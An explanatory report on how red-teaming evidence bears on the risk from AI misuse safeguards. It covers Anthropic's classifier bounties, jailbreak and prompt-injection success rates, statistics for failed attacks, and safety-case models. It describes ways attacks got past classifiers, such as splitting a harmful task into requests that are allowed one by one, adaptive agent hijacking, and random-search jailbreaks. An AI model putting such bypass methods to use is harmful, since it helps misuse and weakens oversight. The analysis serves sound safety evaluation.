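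The final version went through an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. No attack drew answers to all eight questions that were even half as detailed as an undefended model's. Four attacks on the separate classifiers and one on the exchange classifier had met that threshold.

The final version has the best record in the table, but the vulnerability counts are small. At the rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would produce one or none about half the time. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but one tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea, which makes the comparison even less certain. The evidence that the three newer designs as a group are better than the old one is stronger than the evidence for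 ranking them against each other.

Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The smaller rewards could by themselves lower the count of high-risk vulnerabilities, because a tester whose attack worked on six questions had less reason to report it. Other changes could raise the count, such as giving testers the old questions and their grading criteria to practise on.

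Tests of the two-stage system show how much results can depend on who takes part. Nobody in its bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers after more than 3,700 hours of human effort had produced only one full success.

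Anthropic measured false refusals for the final version in a "shadow deployment", running the classifiers on real traffic from December 2025 without letting them block anyone. They would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals measured in early 2025. But in the newer tests, Anthropic's own version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The drop from that baseline is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The saving in computing is much clearer, since the final version uses 3.5% as much as the old pair of classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

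Human attacks also helped Anthropic choose the final design. Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. A probe alone let about 1.4% of the attacks through, and combining it with a small external classifier did better than combining two external classifiers. The probe and the classifier tended to fail on different attacks. The attack success rates for the pairs may be slightly too low, because the researchers tuned each pair's weighting on the same test set. They conclude that people still need to attack the system regularly, since developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit the classifier to a limited set of cases.

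### What recent system cards add

By September 2026, Anthropic was using a similar design in cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and a separate language model that helps decide what to block. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, then repeatedly added attacks from its automated red-teamers, emphasizing long tasks.

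Anthropic's automated test is now adaptive. An attacker model that hasn't been trained to refuse tries to get the guarded model to complete a harmful task, such as a simulated ransomware attack. The attacker can make up to 400 calls, is told when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal, so the test doesn't rely on judging how useful an answer looks. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic had changed the tasks and upgraded one of its graders since its previous report, so it reran the older models as well, which makes the comparison fairer than using their earlier scores.

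Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, also spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers had to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. They didn't get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. They did report 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and judged one to be ordinary repair work. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually.

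The classifier handled those ten correctly by Anthropic's rules. Scale AI, whose graders score a conversation as a whole, might have counted them differently. More testing wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it would be about what the safeguard is supposed to prevent.

The card reports no critical-severity jailbreak, which Anthropic's scale defines as one that is easy to find and turn into an attack, is useful for many tasks, and provides a large gain in capability. This doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, also reports no critical-severity jailbreak and describes the cyber safeguards as about as robust as Fable 5.1's.

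Both cards say that the new models have the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The Fable 5.1 card's table of contents lists a section on the robustness of its cyber safeguards but no equivalent for biology. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August, so earlier results may not apply to the retrained version.

Outside testers can track some of these changes. SecureBio now regularly repeats its 542 expert-written biology prompts. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' results stayed flat between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. Repeating a fixed set of prompts can reveal that a safeguard has changed, but testers need new attacks to find out whether it has become easier to jailbreak.

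A classifier also has to be running to protect a system. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its biological classifiers had not been running on those chats. Red-teaming a classifier would not reveal that kind of gap, however long it lasted, because the testers attack a system in which the classifier is running.

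### Why the hours don't add up

The bounty's 4,720 hours of attack, the public challenge's 3,700 and the successor's 1,736 were spread across more than one version of Constitutional Classifiers, so no single version withstood the combined total of more than 10,000 hours with only one universal jailbreak. Nearly half of those hours were spent attacking a prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and they provide little evidence about a later system that refuses 0.05%.

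The total also leaves out the five attacks that got answers to every question against the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier, because Cunningham and colleagues report those campaigns mainly by number of attempts rather than hours. Including them would raise the number of universal jailbreaks from one to six, not counting those found by experts outside the bounty.

Each new version can also have new weaknesses. An attack that failed against separate input and output classifiers might succeed against a probe, so hours spent failing to break the old system can't be counted toward the new one. The first bounty had ten questions and the later tests had eight, and the feedback, rewards and graders also differed.

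Even hours spent on the same version aren't interchangeable. The person who found the final version's one high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours, while the total of 1,736 hours includes the time of everyone who found nothing. In the public challenge, all the complete successes came in the last two days. A hundred people who each try for an hour may learn much less than one person who spends a hundred hours building on each partial success.

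It would make sense to add up red-teaming hours if several teams attacked one unchanged version with the same questions, access and standard for success. When the versions differ, the tests are more useful for their separate findings. The prototype bounty exposed a software fault outside the classifier, which attacks aimed only at the classifier could easily have missed. The generated test used the same attacks with and without the classifiers, so it could measure how much they helped. Participants in the public challenge found an attack that worked on every question, which no single transformation in the generated test had done. The successor's bounties applied one definition of a serious vulnerability to four designs, and comparing the results showed that reading requests and answers together probably helped.

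Anthropic can save every successful attack and near miss and run them on the next version of the classifiers within hours. That would catch old weaknesses that had returned, and human red-teamers could then spend their time attacking whatever had changed.

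## What failed attacks say about the failure rate

The better a safeguard is, the more of its tests end without a successful attack. FAR.AI's random search, for example, found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A result of zero limits how high the true success rate could be, but it doesn't mean that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose every attack has the same chance p of succeeding, and one attack's result has no bearing on the next. Each attack fails with probability 1 − p, so n attacks in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a long run of failures would be a strange coincidence. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one that solves

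(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1% after 300 failed attacks and about 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Drug researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature has discussed the rule since 1975, and a drug may still cause a side effect that didn't appear in a trial.

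FAR.AI tried 1,000 random attacks on each model, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's toolkit can produce more than 100 million different attacks, so even with a bound this low, anywhere from zero to about 300,000 of them could work on each of these models.

This bound is on the share of attacks that are universal, so each of the 1,000 attacks counts once, even though each was tried on at least 40 harmful requests. Counting the attempts instead, of which there were at least 40,000 per model, would make the bound look tighter than it is (3/40,000, or less than 0.01%). The 500 attacks that FAR.AI's expert chose don't count towards the bound, because they weren't random draws from the toolkit.

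Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a test with even more failed attacks. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate. Willison still advises against using such an assistant where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

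### When attempts resemble one another

The 6,000 emails weren't independent. Each person sent three on average, and someone whose first email failed may well have tried something similar next. The problem is larger with automated attackers, since a program can produce thousands of variations on one idea.

Medical surveys have to deal with this too, because patients at the same practice tend to be alike. If they were identical, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out, there would be no advantage in measuring more than one patient per practice. The standard correction, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* sets out for groups of students, is to divide the sample size by the "design effect":

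design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of attempts in each family of similar attacks, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. ρ is 0 if results in the same family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if attacks in the same family always succeed or fail together.

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts in 100 families of 30, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 29 = 15.5, so the 3,000 attempts give about as much information about the failure rate as 194 independent ones.

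| Correlation within a family | Independent attempts the 3,000 are worth | Upper bound if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Generating more variations barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.5 a family can never be worth more than two independent attempts. If the testers expanded each family from 30 attacks to 3,000, the resulting 300,000 attempts would be worth about 200 independent ones, only six more than before. Adding 100 unrelated attacks would help far more.

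These figures are rough because the design effect was developed for averages, not for runs of zeros. If the families' success rates followed a beta distribution, a standard way to describe rates that vary, the bound at a correlation of 0.5 would be about 0.75% instead of 1.5%. A bigger problem is that testers can't estimate the correlation when every attack fails, because every family has the same result. They would have to estimate it from results on an older safeguard or a weaker model that some of the attacks did beat.

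### From one attempt to many

An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about 10% in 100 and 63% in 1,000. If 3,000 independent attacks all fail in testing, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. The developer therefore can't rule out that an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will probably succeed.

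To be 95% confident that this attacker has less than a 1% chance of succeeding, the developer would need about 300,000 independent test attempts, all failing. For any attacker, meeting the same standard takes about 300 times as many test attempts as the attacker will make.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much a single attempt can miss. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and fairly old model, without any jailbreak. None succeeded on the first try, even with the most lenient grader. They then sent each request 100 times without changing a word, and a stricter grader counted a success for half of them. If all the requests were equally hard, a success rate of only 0.7% per attempt would produce that result. (Some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, and grading errors build up when any one of 100 answers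 can count, so the true share may be lower.)

Real requests aren't equally hard, however, so the formula is unreliable when testers apply it to an average. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's measurements of how often a strong prompt injection attack got past Claude Opus 4.5.

| Attempts | Observed success | Success the formula predicts |
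|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is reasonably accurate at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100, probably because attacks on some targets succeed within a few attempts while attacks on others almost never do. In an extreme case, attacks on one target in ten always succeed and attacks on the other nine never do. The average success rate is then 10% after one attempt and still 10% after a thousand, though the formula would predict nearly 100%.

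Testers could instead measure a separate success rate for each request and apply the formula to each one, but this makes the opposite mistake. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, its measured rate is zero, and the formula gives it no chance of ever succeeding. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

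Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured this error. They made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, then predicted what share of the requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Predictions based on each request's measured success rate were off by an average of 12 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. The predictions were too low in 11 combinations and exactly right in the other, where every request succeeded.

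Their own method assumes that the requests' success rates follow a beta distribution. The share of requests that have never succeeded then shrinks by a steady factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold:

share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

The testers estimate α from how the successes are spread across requests. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. This method reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

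The value of α also explains why a short test can rank two attacks in the wrong order. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, the attack that did worse on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats all failed attacks alike, but one may have had a one in a billion chance of working and another one in a thousand. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can tell such attacks apart. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict what will happen when a model receives far more requests than anyone has tested.

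They call the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour its "elicitation probability". What matters most is the highest one, since a single very effective request can be enough for an attacker. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of requests, such as 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
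3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are in the sample (one in 1,000, two in 1,000 and so on), and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Along the line, each tenfold increase in requests divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose p is 10⁻⁸ for the best of 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ for the best of 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the best of 10,000 should reach 10⁻², and the best of 100,000 should work about one time in ten. A tester who recorded only successes and failures would probably have seen only failures in the first 1,000 requests.

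Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, generating 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, which included samples as small as 100, 72% were that close. Some of the other forecasts missed by far more, which raised the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a factor of about 50.

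About 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is a more dangerous mistake than being too high. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but differs from the probability of useful help. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the most effective request would work more than half the time. That test was still an approximation because it only checked whether answers contained a key word.

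The forecasts can also help testers divide a budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many requests from a cheap attacker model and fewer from an expensive one. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### FAR.AI's cost of a jailbreak

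A success rate can also become a price. Timm and colleagues estimate what an attacker would spend on average to find one universal jailbreak, by multiplying four terms:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × near-duplicate factor

The price per attempt is what the provider charges for the text sent and received, averaged over all the attacks.

The number of attempts per attack depends on how the attacker tests it. In FAR.AI's model, the attacker first tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. An attack that passes is tried on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, about enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If 10% of attacks pass, the average is 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per attack.

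The number of candidates per success is the number of attacks in the pool divided by the number expected to pass both tests. If 20 of 1,000 are expected to pass, the attacker tries 50 on average for each success. In this calculation, Timm and colleagues give no weight to an attack that worked on half of the requests or fewer, full weight to one that worked on at least 90%, and partial weight on a sliding scale to those in between.

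The near-duplicate factor raises the cost when the successful attacks are similar. It is the number of successful attacks, weighted by how likely each is to pass, divided by the number of distinct attacks they are equivalent to. For ten attacks equivalent to only 1.8 distinct ones, the factor is about 5.5. At $0.02 per attempt and with a factor of 1.5, the cost in the invented example is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $26.

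This last term is questionable. If 20 of 1,000 attacks work, someone drawing from that pool at random will need about 50 draws whether or not the 20 are similar. The term makes more sense as an allowance for an attacker with a different pool. Twenty versions of one idea don't help an attacker who never thought of that idea, and a developer might block them all with one fix.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
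|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

FAR.AI calculated its headline figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro more simply, by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. These figures aren't averages of those in the table.

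An attacker who skipped the preliminary test on eight requests and ran every candidate on all 103 would pay between about five and eleven times as much. For chemical weapons on Grok 4.5, the cost would rise from $102 to $719. When Timm and colleagues varied the other settings, the dollar amounts changed but the order of the models didn't, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

### What ">$14,200" means

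FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 12 of the 20 cells. The expected number of successes in those cells is close to zero, and dividing by it would push the cost toward infinity. Timm and colleagues use 3 as the expected number instead, again applying the rule of three. If the true average were three successes in a pool of this size, a search would still find none about 5% of the time. The resulting figure is the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak if such jailbreaks were as common as they could plausibly be, given the failed search.

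The figure is the same in all 12 cells, even though the models differ in price and in how they responded to the attacks. It is also the same with and without the preliminary test, which changed every other estimate severalfold. The figure is therefore a general cap on what the search could show, and it doesn't mean that Grok 4.5's biology safeguards are as strong as Fable 5's.

The formula Timm and colleagues use calculates an average over many searches, but they present the result, $14,200, as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. Individual attackers may pay much less. If the average were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed before spending $1,420, and about one in 100 before spending $142.

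Skilled attackers also need fewer attempts. On Grok 4.5, the expert's attacks were universal 12 times as often as random ones, so someone with that expert's knowledge would need to try about a twelfth as many to find one. An attacker who learns of a working jailbreak from somebody else can skip the search.

Other costs could make the estimate too low. The formula covers only what the provider charges, and Timm and colleagues say that it assumes an attacker who already has their tools. It leaves out the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts. The estimate is best used for comparing models under one method of attack, because it could be far higher or far lower than what real attackers would pay.

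### Counting compute instead of dollars

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure an attacker's effort in computation, which doesn't change when a provider changes its prices. They add up the arithmetic operations used by the target model, any attacker model and the grader, then plot the share of requests broken against the average computation per request. From each curve they calculate the computation needed to break half the requests and a measure of how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation.

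The curves distinguish cases that have the same success rate. Against one model with no safety training, all three kinds of attack succeeded on every request within ten attempts. But reaching a 50% success rate took 9 trillion operations per request with stock templates, 11 trillion when another model revised the attacks, and 59 trillion with a search that used the target model's internal calculations.

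Larger size protected models much more against attacks that need a lot of computation than against attacks that need little. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5, the computation needed to succeed on half the requests rose twentyfold for the internal search but less than threefold for templates. The templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest version within ten attempts. A real attacker would choose the templates, so a developer learns more from the working attack that needs the least computation than from the average over attacks.

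Safety training could also help against one attack and hurt against another. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training took slightly more computation to break with templates than the ordinary version (25 trillion operations instead of 21 trillion). However, the internal search succeeded on 67% of requests to the version with extra training, compared with 36% for the ordinary one.

These results come from small models with at most 8 billion parameters, and each attack had only ten attempts. When an attack didn't succeed on half the requests within ten attempts, Ehghaghi and colleagues report the computation required as infinite. That label is more misleading than FAR.AI's ">$14,200", since an attacker could make an eleventh attempt. Their method is also harder for outsiders to use on closed models, because developers rarely publish the model sizes needed to calculate the computation.

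### When attackers adapt

All of these estimates assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study attackers who adapt, and Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted curve may change with different requests. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run at scale, and Ehghaghi and colleagues left out attacks designed around a particular defence.

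A change of setting alone can make an estimate useless. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate. When the model was operating a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

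An attacker who studies the target can make a bigger difference. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an AI agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack took control of the agent 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used in developing it. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces. Repeating the old attack more times would not have predicted this, because it would only have measured the 11% rate more precisely.

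The formulas fail here because they treat p as fixed, while an adaptive attacker is trying to raise it. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, 1,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success. But if the attacker works out after 500 failures which layer is blocking the requests and finds a way to raise the chance per attempt to 1%, the remaining 500 attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. Ten thousand failed attacks from a static test set could bound the starting rate at 0.03%, but they would not predict this increase.

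One partial remedy is to count attackers instead of attempts, treating each person's whole effort, including what they learn along the way, as a single trial. In Anthropic's first bounty, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak in the classifier itself, so the upper bound is about 1.6% per participant. This is much weaker than a bound based on the number of prompts they sent, but it applies to the chance that a person succeeds, which is closer to what the developer needs to know. At 1.6%, about 16 of 1,000 similar people would succeed.

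The later public challenge used different classifiers and questions, but its result was similar in magnitude. Of the 339 people who passed the first level, four (1.2%) went on to get answers to every question.

Counting people still assumes that future attackers will be like past ones. The failures of 183 bounty hunters over two months don't put an upper bound on the chance that a team with better tools or a year to spend would succeed.

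## From test results to the risk of a deployed classifier

A low attack success rate in testing is informative about risk only if the testers resemble real attackers and the test resembles the product. Developers often don't check whether they do. After launching Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic reported that its own staff, two governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls because of a bypass that Amazon had found. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, officials improvised, and concerns about the safeguards travelled through informal channels.

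Anthropic's statement could still be true, since it classed the bypass as minor. But officials wanted to know how much danger remained, and the lack of a universal jailbreak didn't tell them. Getting from "skilled testers failed" to "the remaining risk is low" takes at least six premises:

1. The testers match real attackers in skill, time and tools.
2. The system they tested is the one that people use.
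3. The test requests stand for the help a real attacker would need.
4. The graders recognise successful attacks.
5. Conditions stay the same after the test.
6. The developer catches any breach before it leads to serious harm.

If one of these premises is false, the risk may still be low, but the tests can't show that it is. Even someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are unrelated, should be only about 53% sure that all six are true.

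### Where the argument can break

Users vastly outnumber testers, and a few of them may have more time or money than any red team. But testers often get help that no attacker would. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the others separately. If testers with that much help fail, an amateur working alone will probably fail too. But a well-funded team might succeed, and so might an amateur who copies an expert's attack from the internet.

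The tested system can also differ from the deployed one. Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 in June and rewrote the rules of its biology classifier over the summer, so much of the pre-launch testing was of classifiers it has since replaced. Even without a new release, changing a model's reasoning effort can change its evaluation score, as NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out.

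Developers can reply that they retest after changes, and outside evaluators try to limit the mismatch between tested and deployed versions. SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the planned deployment, including the tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. The effects of some changes are also easy to predict. For example, a stricter threshold on the same classifier can only block more. But retesting sometimes fails for mundane reasons. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

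A safeguard might block every test request and still let through others that give an attacker what they need. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that coverage can be uneven even within one kind of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests without a jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests having experts write requests for every stage of a harmful project, in the proportions an attacker would need, and hiding them from the people who build the safeguards. If there are too many routes to harm to test them all, testers can use the tasks closest to legitimate work. Someone who can't get those past the safeguards probably can't get more blatant ones past either, though a developer would need evidence for that.

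Graders miss successful jailbreaks, and FAR.AI's graders missed a third of those in biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, also argue that developers, who usually grade jailbreak reports themselves, benefit from understating the severity of jailbreaks. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.) Independent experts can reduce both problems by rereading near misses and comparing the answers with those of an unguarded model. Grading can also overstate the danger. UK AISI cautions that a model's compliance with a forbidden request doesn't show that its answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

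Conditions change because attackers learn. UK AISI's safeguards team has attacked models from most of the leading developers. Xander Davies, a member of the team, says in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that it has developed more sophisticated attacks every time the defenders have made progress. Developers can respond by testing continuously, but that supports the weaker conclusion that the risk will stay low until the next check.

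Finally, a developer may notice a breach too late. Clymer and colleagues argue that an amateur's weapons project would probably take months, which leaves time to fix the safeguards or cut off access. This doesn't help if someone can do serious damage within days, and the paper leaves such threats as an open question.

### From evasion time to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Their imaginary developer has to show that its AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year. The case covers people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only attempts that last more than two weeks.

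Red-teamers first try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each person spends getting past the safeguards. The developer tells them when it would have banned their accounts and adds time to their score, but it doesn't ban them, since that would interrupt the search and make the results erratic. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

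An "uplift model" then converts the delay into harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The average depends on how long people keep trying. The safeguards affect it by slowing them down:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given time, r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number of requests per day a person would make if nothing blocked them, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. Someone with r answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but getting those answers takes E(r) longer with safeguards.

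In an invented example, 100 people try to make a toxin each year, and a successful attempt kills 1,000 people on average. Without safeguards, each person gets one useful answer a day. Red-teamers take an extra day and a half per answer to get past the safeguards, and replacing banned accounts adds another half day. Each answer therefore takes three days instead of one, so people progress at a third of the speed.

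| Days before giving up | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with an unguarded assistant | Success with a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 90 | 30% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 270 | 10% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |

The last column follows from the one before it. Ninety days with safeguards are worth 30 days without them, so the chance of success is 0.1%. (The example assumes that ten unguarded days aren't enough to succeed.)

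Weighting each row by its share of attempts gives an average chance of success of 0.023% with no assistant, 0.86% with an unguarded one and 0.13% with a guarded one. At 100 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the expected deaths are 23, 860 and 130 a year. The guarded assistant adds 130 − 23 = 107 deaths a year, and the unguarded one would add 837. If the developer had set its limit at 150, it could release the guarded version.

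Suppose that someone in a bounty programme finds a technique that halves the delay to one day per answer. People then progress at half speed instead of a third of full speed, so in 30, 90 and 270 days they get as far as they would in 15, 45 and 135 days without safeguards. If their chances of success at those points are 0%, 0.25% and 2%, expected deaths rise to 275, of which the assistant adds 252. The developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

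### Which numbers are judgement

Red-teaming supplied only a small part of this calculation.

| Input | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | Expert judgement |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | Expert judgement |
| How long people keep trying | 30, 90 or 270 days | Expert judgement |
| Success with no assistant | 0% to 0.2% | Expert judgement |
| Success with an unguarded assistant | 0% to 5% | Judgement informed by capability tests |
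| Answers per day without safeguards | 1 | Judgement informed by capability tests |
| Delay from safeguards other than bans | 1.5 days per answer | Red-teaming, extended beyond the test |
| Delay from bans | 0.5 days per answer | A separate test, plus judgement about illegal methods that testers can't try |

Judgements can affect the estimate as much as measurements do. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but more people might try if they had a capable assistant. If the assistant doubled the number of attempts, the guarded version would add 2 × 130 − 23 = 237 deaths instead of 107. That increase is nearly as large as the one from halving the delay, and no red team could have detected the extra attempts.

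The risk also depends on how the delay is spread across answers, which the average delay doesn't show. Suppose testers spend 60 days finding a universal jailbreak and then get every answer without further delay. Over the first 30 answers, this also averages two days per answer. Someone who gives up after 90 days gets 30 days of progress, the same as before. But someone who persists for 270 days now gets 210 days of progress instead of 90, so their chance of success rises from 1% to between 2% and 5%.

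Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values and that an uncertain model is generally better than none. Its greatest strength is that it makes disagreements specific, since anyone who thinks 107 is too low has to say which input is wrong. But a range would reflect the uncertainty in the inputs better than a single figure, and that range could easily include both 20 and 1,000.

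They also use the model to decide how quickly a developer must react. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but people partway through a project still need time to finish it. Annual risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer who can respond within one month can act before that happens. They describe the one-month figure as arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the same judgements as the rest of the model.

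UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this safety case as one option. A developer could instead argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or that society can withstand the misuse, for example because defenders have strengthened critical infrastructure.

### The institute's five steps

The safety case builds on a more general procedure in UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. For a toxin classifier, it might go like this:

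1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, such as keeping someone with some university biology from getting usable help to make a toxin. It also says which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming.
2. It lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as the classifier, limit what people can get from the model. Access safeguards, such as bans, keep dangerous people out. Maintenance safeguards, such as a process for fixing new jailbreaks, keep the rest working.
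3. It gathers evidence from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Outsiders either produce some of this evidence or review it.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, writes down why and shows the reasoning to outsiders. The institute would also like developers to publish a version, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

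Writing the requirement first makes it harder to pick a convenient standard after seeing the results. But the steps don't specify how much evidence is enough, and the uplift model is an attempt to do so.

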